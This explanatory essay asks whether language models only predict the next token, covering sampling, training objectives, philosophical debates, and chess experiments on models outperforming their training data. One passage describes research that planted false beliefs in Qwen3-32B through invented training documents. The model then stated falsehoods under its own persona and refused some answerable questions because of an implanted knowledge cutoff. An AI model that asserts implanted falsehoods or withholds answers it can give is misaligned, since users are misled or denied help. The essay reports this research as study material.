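# Are language models still predicting the next token when they produce something new and useful?

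## What does it mean to say that a language model predicts the next token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such networks. Engineers first train the network on a vast amount of existing text, and its only task is to predict how the text continues. In 2025 and 2026, models with further training wrote proofs and programs that appear in no earlier text. It is less obvious what "predicting" such a text would mean, although many people conclude from this first stage of training that predicting is all these systems ever do.

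*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), a guide for mathematicians, still defines a language model in one sentence as a machine that predicts the next token. Whether that definition is true depends on whether it describes how the model produces text, how it was trained, or the computation inside the network.

### Tokens and probabilities

A token is a word or a piece of a word. "Apple" can be one token, while "unbelievable" might split into "un", "believ" and "able". Engineers fix the set of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts, usually with byte-pair encoding, which was first used to compress files. This method finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, turns that pair into a new symbol, and repeats. *Large Language Models*, a mathematical account by Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), gives the example of the string abcababc. The most common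 pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three symbols to five. On text from the internet, the method produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens or more, and most common words end up as a single token.

The network is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to one. After "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be" and spreads the rest over all the other tokens. Predicting the next token means assigning these probabilities, so the prediction is the whole distribution rather than a single token.

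This may sound too local to have much to do with an essay or a proof. The chain rule of probability supplies the connection. For a text of $L$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_L$,

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_L)=\prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(x_\ell \mid x_1,\dots,x_{\ell-1}).$$

The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of each later token given all the tokens before it. If a three-token text has next-token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its probability is 0.1. This rule is exact, so the correct next-token probabilities for every possible beginning determine the probability of every complete text.

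The network alone writes nothing. A small program around it draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text, feeds the longer text back in and draws again, until a special end token comes up. A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The program divides the network's raw scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescaling. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the":

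| Next token | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| sofa | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| roof | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, the rule of always taking the most likely token. Greedy decoding does not always produce the most likely text. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its most likely successor has probability 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and its most likely successor has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a pair with probability 0.18, but the pair that starts with B has probability 0.36. Finding the most likely text with certainty would require comparing all possible continuations, and their number grows exponentially with length. Someone therefore has to choose a rule for turning predictions into text, because the predictions alone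 do not determine one.

### How training sets the probabilities

Pretraining, the first stage, scores the model by its cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that token had probability 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats (the nat is the unit for natural logarithms). The loss would be only 0.11 nats for a probability of 0.9, and 4.61 nats for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the total loss. For the three-token text above, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats. Their sum, 2.30 nats, is the loss for the whole text and equals −ln 0.1.

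A lower loss means that the model more closely matches the source of its training text. Baptista and colleagues show that minimising the average loss is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the source and the model. A flexible enough model at the minimum would reproduce the source's next-token probabilities exactly. The source is the reference distribution, which supplies the samples that predictions are judged against. For pretraining, Baptista and colleagues take it to be all the text on Earth. Developers use a large sample of that text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.

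This score favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. The method doesn't rule out the continuation "2*2=5", though a well-trained model gives it a low probability. When Baptista and colleagues asked a small model, with 3 billion parameters, to multiply 473 by 45, it answered 21385. The correct answer is 21285, which the same model gave after they added suitable guiding text to the prompt. The wrong answer differs from the right one by a single digit, which is the kind of error to expect when a model is scored on resemblance.

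Pretraining produces a base model. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine", because it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then use instruction tuning, which trains the model on a much smaller set of prompts and good responses that people have chosen. The loss is the same as in pretraining, so the model is still being trained to predict the next token.

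Training then switches to reinforcement learning (RL). In RL from human preferences, the model writes its own responses, and a reward function that approximates people's preferences scores them. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities close to what they were before RL. RL with a verifier replaces the preference score with a check. For example, a program runs tests on a piece of code or compares a final answer with the known one, and training reinforces whatever passes. Developers use this stage to make reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

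### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that a model "predicts the next token" can mean that it emits one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. This describes the model's interface, and it is true of nearly all widely used language models, though not of diffusion language models, which refine a whole block of text at once, starting from noise. But the description is not very informative, because a person typing, even a mathematician typing up a theorem, also emits one character after another. By the chain rule, the typist's output has next-character probabilities too, even if nobody can calculate them. The one real difference is that a typist can go back and change earlier text, while the basic sampling loop never changes a token it has emitted. Still, producing text piece by piece does not by itself imply a limit on its quality or novelty.

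The sentence may instead mean that developers trained the model to match existing text. The training record settles whether this is true. It is fully true of a base model, and also of an instruction-tuned model, although the text that model learned to match was hand-picked. It is only partly true of a model that has also been trained with reinforcement learning (RL), because in that stage the model learns from scores on its own output and has no existing text to match.

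Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a thing's function changes when somebody re-optimises it for a new use. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy after children played with it and the manufacturer added colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers seem never to have reworked the basic product for that purpose, so on this view it is still a water displacer. Language models are more like Play-Doh, because developers re-optimise them to answer questions and give advice. This is a good argument about what the models are for, but a weaker one about how much they have changed, since a light adjustment would count as re-optimising just as a drastic one would.

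The strongest claim is that guessing the next word is all that happens inside the model. This is true of an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that consists only of a table of how often each word followed the few words before it. It would be false of a network that also works out other things before producing its probabilities, such as an intermediate result in a calculation or the word that will end a line of verse. Finding out whether a network does this requires studying its internals, because the loss depends only on the final probabilities and not on how the network computed them.

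Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common inference that, because pretraining minimises next-token error, language models only predict tokens and therefore cannot reason. They object that this inference leaves out later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. Their argument does not establish that any model reasons, but it moves the dispute from the training objective to the trained network, where evidence is available.

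Much of the trouble comes from the word "just". It adds the claim that nothing else worth mentioning is going on, and it lets a speaker move from the interface claim, which hardly anyone disputes, to the process claim, which needs its own evidence. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly objects that phrases like "just autocomplete" carry implications that are false or at least not obvious, such as that the models only memorise and cannot generalise. Grzankowski and colleagues add that "just" confuses levels of description, and that this matters in practice. If everyone believed these systems were mere predictors, it would be hard to see why anyone should hold them to the standards we apply to a source of advice.

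### Shanahan's "engineering fact" and the stochastic parrot

Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, defends this view in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He considers the objection that models must do more than "just" predict the next token, because they sometimes solve reasoning problems that are not in their training data. He replies that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". He finds it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve such problems, even if unreliably.

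Prediction in Shanahan's sense is not limited to pasting together old fragments, and it covers some outputs that nobody has written before. One of his examples is a prompt that pairs "brink, brank" with "brunk" and "spliffy, splaffy" with "spluffy", and then gives "crick, crack". The most likely continuation is "cruck". A model can predict this without having seen the line, because human text contains many lists whose items share a pattern, and a model of that text can learn to complete such lists in general.

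His statement is also narrower than it sounds. By "LLM" he means only the function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one, without the sampling loop, the chat interface or any tools. The statement is true of that function more or less by definition. He is much more guarded about the internal process. He allows that training may have produced mechanisms that deserve a higher-level description, though he doubts that a bare model could have beliefs. He also says that only reverse engineering could show whether a model's arguments follow from a process faithful to logic. Some readers took him for a reductionist, a reading he rejected in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024). He would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, rather than "reduced to" it. The correction matters because a hard problem can be just as hard after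 it is cast as prediction.

Shanahan's account is weaker on later training. He holds that RL from human preferences leaves a model of human text that has been "slightly skewed". His example is an imaginary divisive politician, Boris Frump. Before such training, the most likely ways to complete "Boris Frump is a" might be a compliment and a crude insult. Afterwards, the model might offer "a well-known politician". That is a small shift, since people write all three kinds of phrase. But training with a verifier rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have been likely to write them, and the politician example doesn't show how far that can move a model. In the same paper, Shanahan also imagines training a model from random tokens by human ratings alone, over geological time, until it rivals a conventional one. He concludes that what the final model is like matters more than how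 it was made. If he is right, the claim about training gives little support to either side of the dispute.

People often conflate Shanahan's view with the "stochastic parrot", a phrase from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Shanahan expressly takes no position on meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that the claim about prediction and the claim about meaning don't obviously imply each other. A mechanism that predicts words might, in principle, use their meaning to do so, and a real parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything. They suspect that the argument over meaning will depend on whether one accepts that the pattern of a word's use alongside other words can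 amount to its meaning.

People have used the phrase "stochastic parrot" more broadly since 2021. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay hostile to the label, counts at least seven different claims that people now make with it. One is that language models only chain tokens together according to how often one follows another, which the essay treats as refuted. Another is that reasoning requires a speaker whom others can hold to account, which the essay concedes no engineering result could refute. A correct new proof from a model would therefore be good evidence against the claim that models put words together "haphazardly", but it would do little to settle the dispute about meaning.

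## What is there to predict when the answer does not exist yet?

People check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, and pretraining checks a language model's probabilities against the token that came next. Nobody can check a new proof this way, because no earlier text contains it. Mathematicians can still find out whether the proof is valid, but that doesn't involve matching it against existing text.

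We can judge a language model by how well its probabilities fit samples from a reference distribution, such as human text, or by whether its output does a job, for example whether a program runs. These two standards often agree, but they can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### The better helper can be the worse predictor

Suppose a question asks for a prime factor of 8,051, which is 83 × 97, and human writers answer it correctly 30% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat all right answers as one outcome and all wrong answers as another. If a model gives the right answer probability $q$, its average cross-entropy loss on the human answers is

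$$-0.3\ln q-0.7\ln(1-q).$$

This is smallest when $q$ is 0.3, so the best predictor gives the right answer exactly as often as people do.

| Probability of the right answer | Loss on human answers (nats) | Share of its answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.61 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 60% |
| 0.98 | 2.74 | 98% |

The model in the bottom row is the best one to use for finding a factor, but it is by far the worst at predicting what people write. Its loss is high because 70% of the human answers are wrong, and it assigned a probability of only 0.02 to a wrong answer. A model that was always right would assign wrong answers zero probability, so its loss would be infinite.

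The conflict comes entirely from the writers' mistakes. If people answered correctly 98% of the time, the model in the bottom row would be both the best predictor and an excellent helper. This is why next-token prediction alone can produce much useful text on subjects where most of what people write is correct.

If the question used a 600-digit product of two large primes that nobody has factored instead of 8,051, most people who responded would admit that they don't know, and a few would guess. The best predictor of their responses would give almost no probability to either true factor. A computer could confirm a correct factor with a single division, but there is no correct human answer for a model to match.

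A model can predict some new text. For example, it can predict "cruck" in Shanahan's word list without having seen the line, because people would continue the list that way. That reason does not apply when the people who supply the reference distribution would not produce the answer themselves.

### Matching a source and giving an answer

Wagner and Abend make a similar distinction in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025). They call matching a source "distribution estimation" and returning a single good answer "response prediction". The second name is confusing here because it refers to producing an answer, not to matching what people write.

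The main example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails, say 60% of the time. If a model continues a sentence about how the coin landed, its answer will reflect how often people write "heads", which may be more often than the coin lands that way. If someone asks the model for the chance of heads, it should report 60%. But if someone asks it to guess the next toss, it should always say heads, which will be right 60% of the time. If it matched the coin's frequencies instead, saying heads 60% of the time and tails 40%, it would be right only 52% of the time.

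The same difference matters for questions of fact. Wagner and Abend imagine a population in which 80% say the Earth is round, 10% say it is flat and 10% are unsure. A model that matched this population would argue for a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence. Its answers would be useless for learning the shape of the Earth, even though they accurately reflected what people believe.

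What a model is aiming for also affects how researchers should read its probabilities. A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with, say, 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Many studies treat the probability that a model will generate an answer as its confidence in that answer, and find that language models are poorly calibrated and that instruction tuning makes this worse. Wagner and Abend reply that a model aiming for accuracy should give its best answer every time, even when that answer is far from certain. On this view, the way to find out how sure the model is is to ask it to state a probability in words.

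Always choosing the most probable option is a simple way to turn a distribution into an answer. Wagner and Abend note that, with ideal probabilities, this rule makes the fewest errors, but those errors are measured against what the source says. Suppose that 20% of people answer 83 to the factoring question, 10% answer 97, and the wrong answers are scattered over dozens of numbers. The rule then picks 83 every time, so a model that matches people who are usually wrong can still give the right answer every time. If instead 35% of people claim that 8,051 is itself prime, the rule picks that claim every time. We can find out which of these situations a model is in by dividing 8,051 by the proposed factor, but not by looking at the human distribution.

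Wagner and Abend's argument rests on definitions and examples, not new experiments, and they acknowledge that their assumption of a stable distribution behind all language is probably too simple. But it does show that a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer may still be matching text. After "The keys to the cabinet", an ideal model of text divides its probability between "are" and "is" according to how often people write each. If the prompt quotes the same words and asks which word is most likely to come next, the probability of "are" should be close to 1, because people who answer such a question try to name the most likely word. A model that matches their answers can therefore produce the same output as one optimized to be correct.

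### Simulating a writer

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment called janus proposed thinking of a base model as a simulator, more like a law of physics than a person. In this view, the prompt describes a situation, the sampling loop draws a continuation from the learned distribution, and the longer text becomes the next situation. Characters in the text, which janus calls simulacra, may have goals and opinions without the network having them, just as animals have goals that the laws of motion do not.

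The account explains why the same base model can produce a correct factor in one setting and nonsense in another. The output depends on the kind of author the prompt suggests, such as a careful one for a textbook or a careless one for a hurried forum thread. In both cases the model samples a plausible continuation, which may contain a mistake. The account also allows for situations that nobody has described before, since a learned rule can apply to new starting points.

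The essay *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* argues for the word "predictor" and objects that "simulation" suggests one definite world with one definite author. Its example is the opening of a news story in which someone sees the politician John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. In a rough check, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 model gave about a 90% probability that the story came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Even then, its predictions would have to cover many possible writers and publication dates. Readers replied that the simulator account always meant a distribution over possible worlds, which narrows as the text supplies more detail. The essay's author accepted this as the right reading, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which word to use.

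The essay's other objection is more serious, because it applies to any account on which good prediction explains good writing. Suppose a language model is given a new token that never occurs in its training text. If the model always assigns this token a probability of 1% and scales the other probabilities down to 99% of what they were, its loss on real text rises by only −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. But when the model writes, the chance that it avoids the new token for 1,000 draws is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. So about 99.996% of its 1,000-token texts contain something that no human text contains.

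No training text includes the new token, so the loss never covers what follows it, and the model's continuation can be anything. The example works because the loss is an average over texts from the source, while generation depends on the model's own texts. The small error per token also adds up to about 10 nats of extra loss over 1,000 tokens. A short answer would be much safer, since only about 10% of the model's 10-token texts would contain the new token.

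In another example from the essay, the loss need not rise at all. Suppose every text starts with 30 tokens that are a cryptographic hash of the 30 random tokens after them. A cryptographic hash is a scrambled summary that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A model that reads from left to right sees the hash first and can't work out the tokens it came from, so it can only guess them. When the model writes its own text, the hash will almost certainly not match the tokens after it. Once all 60 tokens are written, the model could compute the hash and find the mismatch. Real texts never contain a mismatch, so the model could then behave in any way without affecting its loss.

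A simple program could write such texts perfectly by choosing the 30 random tokens, computing their hash, and printing the hash first. The program can generate these texts without being able to predict them, so the ability to produce a text does not guarantee the ability to predict it either. Similarly, multiplying two primes is easier than factoring their product. Someone who starts with 83 and 97 can easily write "8,051 = 83 × 97", but a model that has reached the equals sign must find the factors.

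These artificial examples show what a low loss permits, not what real models usually do. As a possible real example, the essay notes that language models sampled at temperature 1 often fall into repetitive loops that people would almost never write, though its author is not confident that this is the same problem. The essay also grants that the gap between predicting and generating closes for a model with the lowest possible loss. But even that model would answer the factoring question correctly only 30% of the time.

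### "What an ideal solver would write"

Someone who wants to keep the word "prediction" can change the reference distribution and say that a model that solves a new problem is predicting what an ideal solver would write. The better helper then has the lower loss on 8,051. An ideal solver always gives a right answer, so the model that gives it a probability of 0.98 has a loss of 0.02 nats, while the model that matched human writers has a loss of 1.20 nats.

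Saying that a model predicts what some writer would write is informative only if we can find out what that writer would write without looking at the model. Otherwise the claim is trivially true, because every model perfectly matches the distribution of its own outputs. For human text, we can compare the model's predictions with the great deal that people have written, but we have no text by an ideal solver of an open problem to use for comparison.

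Assuming that the solver is ideal doesn't determine a distribution over answers, either. One ideal solver might always answer 83 and another might always answer 97. A model that answers 97 with probability 0.98 predicts the second solver almost perfectly and the first very badly, yet its usual answer is correct because both numbers pass the division check. Similarly, a proof checker accepts many different proofs of a theorem, but it doesn't determine how often a solver should write each one.

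The claim that a model predicts a particular writer can be tested when that writer makes mistakes, because the model should repeat them even if it gives the right answer in other settings. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a research note from April 2026, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B, a chat model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on about 20,000 invented documents. The documents stated that Qwen3 holds a certain belief and that the belief is false. One such belief was about the role of lipoic acid in an enzyme.

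The researchers then questioned the model under different system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. If the model is predicting what the Qwen3 character would say, it should state the falsehood when told that it is Qwen3, but not when told that it is Claude, a model from Anthropic. If it is simply using what it has learned to give good answers, it should tell the truth in both cases.

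The model stated the lipoic acid falsehood more often under the Qwen3 prompts, and most often when told to play the role of Qwen3. The effect was weaker for false beliefs that could harm a user, such as one about how a toxic nickel compound forms. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the model attributed the belief to Qwen3 but did not state it as its own.

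The researchers also taught the model facts from 2025, along with the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. The model then refused to answer questions about those facts 5% or 6% of the time under the ordinary Qwen3 prompts, compared with 2% when prompted as Claude and never without a system prompt. They conclude that the model behaves like a predictor of its character to some extent, but mostly does not. Even this small effect may be an overestimate, because the model could treat "you are Qwen3" as an instruction to play a role. Anthropic, which has proposed its own account of assistants as personas, also says that whether anything outside the persona has agency is an important open question.

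This kind of experiment could not test the ideal solver claim, because an ideal solver has no mistakes to repeat. A defender can count every correct output as a good prediction and every error as a failure to predict well enough. The description then fits whatever the model does, so it gives no information about how the model does it.

### Is conditioning on "correct" prediction or search?

There is a more careful version of the rescue, which does without an imaginary solver. It starts from the distribution of human answers and keeps only the correct ones. For a question $x$ and any correct answer $y$,

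$$p(y\mid x,\text{correct})=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(\text{correct}\mid x)},$$

and every wrong answer gets probability zero. For 8,051, the formula divides by 0.30, so the total probability of a right answer rises from 0.30 to 1. This is an ordinary conditional probability. It describes what human answers are like, given that they are right, and in that sense it is a prediction.

The formula does not give a method for finding such an answer. One method is to draw answers, check each one and discard the failures. With a success rate of 0.30, this takes 3.3 draws on average. If one attempt in a billion solved an open problem, it would take a billion draws on average, and most people would call that a search. It would also be correct to call it prediction, but that word describes only the distribution the answer comes from and omits the work of getting it, which grows as successes become rarer.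 If no attempt from the reference distribution could ever succeed, the formula would divide by zero, so there would be no conditional distribution to predict.

Writing "the following answer is correct" in the prompt conditions the prediction on people calling an answer correct, which they also do with many wrong answers. Suppose writers attach those words to 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 30 out of 100 answers to the factoring question are right, 27 right answers and 42 wrong ones carry the label. A perfect predictor given the label would then be right 39% of the time.

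Worked examples can do better. Wagner and Abend treat a prompt as evidence about which rule for responding is in force. If $f$ is such a rule, then

$$p(f\mid \text{prompt})\propto p(f)\,p(\text{prompt}\mid f).$$

In a hypothetical population, 20% of writers are careful and factor numbers correctly 90% of the time, while the other 80% are careless and succeed 15% of the time. Together they are right 30% of the time, as before. If the prompt contains three questions of similar difficulty, each answered correctly by the same writer, the probability that this writer is careful rises from 20% to 98%, and the probability that the writer's next answer is right rises from 30% to 89%.

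This is prediction in the strict sense, and it has nearly tripled the success rate. But further examples can't raise the rate above 90%, because no writer in this simple mixture does better than that. Training can also change which rule applies. According to Wagner and Abend's analysis, instruction tuning changes how the rule depends on the prompt, and RL from human preferences changes how likely each rule is to begin with. Theorists have also described RL with a KL penalty as a kind of conditioning. Under all of these descriptions, something other than human text must still determine which new answers are correct.

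### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*) that "prediction" is the wrong word for what a prompted model does. Someone who predicts an event can wait and see what happens, so there is a ground truth to learn from. In a conversation, Sutton argues, a model's next token is an action, because the model is saying something to the world and not forecasting how the world will respond. He says "there's no right thing to say" because nothing in the setup defines a goal that would make one reply better than another.

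Sutton is right that the model's role changes when it writes. There is no longer an independent next token, as there is in pretraining, to check its probabilities against.

Patel replied that a model can say what it expects a user to answer. Sutton responded that the model will not be surprised if the user answers differently, meaning that it will not change as a result. Patel pointed out that models do change course within a conversation, for example by trying another approach to a maths problem when the first fails. They seem to be talking about different things. A base model gives probabilities to the user's words, as it does to any other text, so it makes a prediction that someone could check. But its weights stay fixed in ordinary use, so the user's answer does not change it permanently. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* makes the related point that the text GPT models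 produce affects the world, but the models do not yet perceive those effects, because training happens only occasionally and uses old data. This limits learning from experience, but it doesn't show that there was no right answer to predict.

Patel then raised the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Sutton allowed that mathematics is different. A system can have the goal of finding a proof, he said, and these models are "in some way given that goal". He didn't think this would extend to the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions. His concession covers the cases where a checkable answer does not exist yet, because a verifier can define what counts as a correct answer before anyone has produced one. Sutton's objection therefore applies to a base model used on its own and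 to open-ended conversation, but much less to a model trained on problems whose answers can be checked.

Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, later described imitation as RL with episodes that are one token long, in which the model earns a reward for predicting the true token. But that reward is still for agreement with people, which Patel accepts is not ground truth. On the factoring question, 70% of the human answers would reward the model for getting it wrong. His better argument is that imitation makes it possible to learn from ground truth. A model starting from nothing would almost never solve an Olympiad problem, so checking its answers would almost never produce a reward. A model trained on human text solves some of them, and further training can build on those successes.

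Other replies accept much of Sutton's description but not his verdict. Willison quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who says that developers are building "ghosts or spirits" by imitation, not animals. Karpathy considers this a different kind of intelligence, which developers could make somewhat more animal-like over time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* is less sympathetic and accuses Sutton of essentialism, which here means insisting that language models can never do something because they lack a supposedly essential ingredient, even when someone points out that they already do it.

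One commenter on that post supports Sutton with a thought experiment. Suppose someone replaced every text about the origin of life with plausible but subtly wrong theories. A model trained on those texts would presumably repeat the theories. A student who had read nothing else might repeat them too, but the student could eventually test them in a laboratory, and pretraining includes no such step.

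## Can a predictor of human text do better than the people who wrote it?

A model trained only to predict human text might do better than the people who wrote it. Some text is harder to predict than to write, so a model might need abilities that the writers lacked in order to predict it well. The ideal predictor in the factoring example is right 30% of the time because the human writers are, but the people who run a model can sample from its predictions in a way that removes many of the writers' mistakes.

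### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, asks the reader to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of all the text on the internet. He then asks whether the difficulty of this task stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of that text.

His simplest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. The writer only has to multiply, but the predictor has to factor. Suppose a line begins with 8,051 and the smaller factor, 83, comes next as a single token. A model that guesses evenly among the 21 two-digit primes has a loss of ln 21, or about 3.04 nats, on that token, while a model that can factor has a loss close to zero. So training favours better factoring even if the list's author couldn't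 factor at all.

Unlike most of the human answers to the earlier factoring question, the answers in this list are right, because its author started with the factors and multiplied them. Yudkowsky argues that a lot of ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists writing up their results already know how the experiment came out, and a reporter knows what happened that day, but a predictor has to work these things out before the text states them. People also spend hours writing text that the network has to predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

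Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to human error. An actress who knows someone well enough to play them convincingly will reproduce their mistakes, but she isn't necessarily as prone to making them herself. The same is true of a model that reproduces human mistakes. He concludes that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", and that it would be surprising if models that learned it ended up thinking the way people do.

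Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 interview with Patel that a model can't be good at this task unless it grasps the "underlying reality" behind the text. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an example from 2017. Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. He found that it had also learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, because an angry review continues differently from a happy one. The reviewer's mood is part of what produced the text, and the model learned to detect it without anyone labelling it. But a mood is far simpler than the reasoning behind a proof, so the example only weakly supports Sutskever's general claim.

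The main reply in the comments on Yudkowsky's post is that we can't infer much about what a trained model learns from how hard its task would be to do perfectly. Predicting winning lottery numbers is hard, for example, but we can't judge how clever people are from the fact that they try. A network has limited capacity, and training tends to use it where it reduces the loss most efficiently. If one token in a billion is a prime factor from such a list, learning to factor perfectly would reduce the average loss by only about three billionths of a nat. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT models obviously won't learn to factor products of large primes.

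The same commenter objected to the comparison with "being an actual human" because human brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to refute the idea that a system trained to imitate people can't become smarter than they are. The commenter agreed that this idea is wrong, so the remaining dispute is about how much we can infer from the task alone.

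A later reviewer of the post fairly complained that its title is about what GPT models are, while its argument covers only what they are trained to do. The reviewer also called the question "academic in 2024", because developers no longer train models on human text alone. But the question still matters for deciding how much of a model's success to attribute to the later training.

### People and models at the same guessing game

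By 2022, language models predicted the next token better than people did. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token in passages from the web, and showed them the right one after every guess. Over 18,530 guesses, the participants averaged 29% correct, compared with 56% for GPT-3 on the same dataset. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't help much.

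A single best guess doesn't capture the whole distribution, so the researchers ran another experiment to estimate people's loss. Participants saw two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and said how likely each was to be the real one. Their estimated loss was higher than that model's. The format may explain part of the gap, because people are bad at stating precise probabilities and could only choose from eleven options. In the guessing game, unfamiliar tokens may also have hurt people, since the gap was much smaller on whole words.

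These results support Yudkowsky's claim that predicting text can be harder than writing it. People wrote more coherently than GPT-2 but were worse at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to cover all the plausible ones. GPT-2 was superhuman at its training task but still wrote badly, which weakens the case for inferring general intelligence from good prediction. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have predicted better than people by storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that a good predictor may still plan poorly.

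### How sampling can remove mistakes

Suppose there are five possible moves in a chess position. Players choose the best one 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly will play the best move 40% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, each probability is squared and then rescaled, which gives the best move

$$\frac{0.40^2}{0.40^2+4\times 0.15^2}=0.64.$$

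As the temperature approaches zero, the model plays the best move every time, because the best move is also the most popular one. It does better even though its predictions haven't changed and it has received no information about which move is best.

Now suppose that in another position, 55% of players make the same tempting mistake, 30% find the best move, and the other three moves get 5% each. Here, lowering the temperature makes the model play worse.

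| Temperature | Best move when mistakes are scattered | Best move when most players share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 93% | 8% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

As in the factoring example, low temperature works like a vote, which removes scattered mistakes but amplifies a shared one.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word "transcendence" for a model that outperforms every one of the experts who produced its training data. They prove that this is impossible at temperature 1 if every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer to any given question. A perfect predictor then gives each answer with the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

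$$R(\text{model})=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(\text{expert}_i)\le \max_i R(\text{expert}_i).$$

For example, if three players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time. That is the average of the three rates, so it can't be higher than the best player's.

Lowering the temperature removes this limit. Suppose two players each choose the best move 40% of the time, but otherwise one always makes mistake A and the other always makes mistake B. Near temperature zero, a model of either player alone would almost always make that player's usual mistake. A model of both would average their choices, giving 40% to the best move and 30% to each mistake, so it would almost always play the best move.

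Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model can surpass a single teacher whose mistakes are random. If a player knows which of five moves is best but picks at random half the time, they play the best move 60% of the time and each other move 10% of the time. A model that learns these frequencies can play the best move more often than the player does if it is sampled at low temperature, which favors the most likely move.

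### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small language models of about 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. One model's training games came only from players rated up to 1000, and the limits for two others were 1300 and 1500. The models learned to predict the text of the game record one character at a time. The researchers never gave them the rules, a view of the board or the players' ratings.

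They then rated each model by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. On the usual scale, a 1500 player should score about 95% against a 1000 player. The two models exceeded their limits only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

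The average improvement per move was small. In positions from 100 games by the weakest-trained model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%. But the gain exceeded five percentage points in some positions, which is consistent with the model avoiding occasional serious blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from 23% to 30%.

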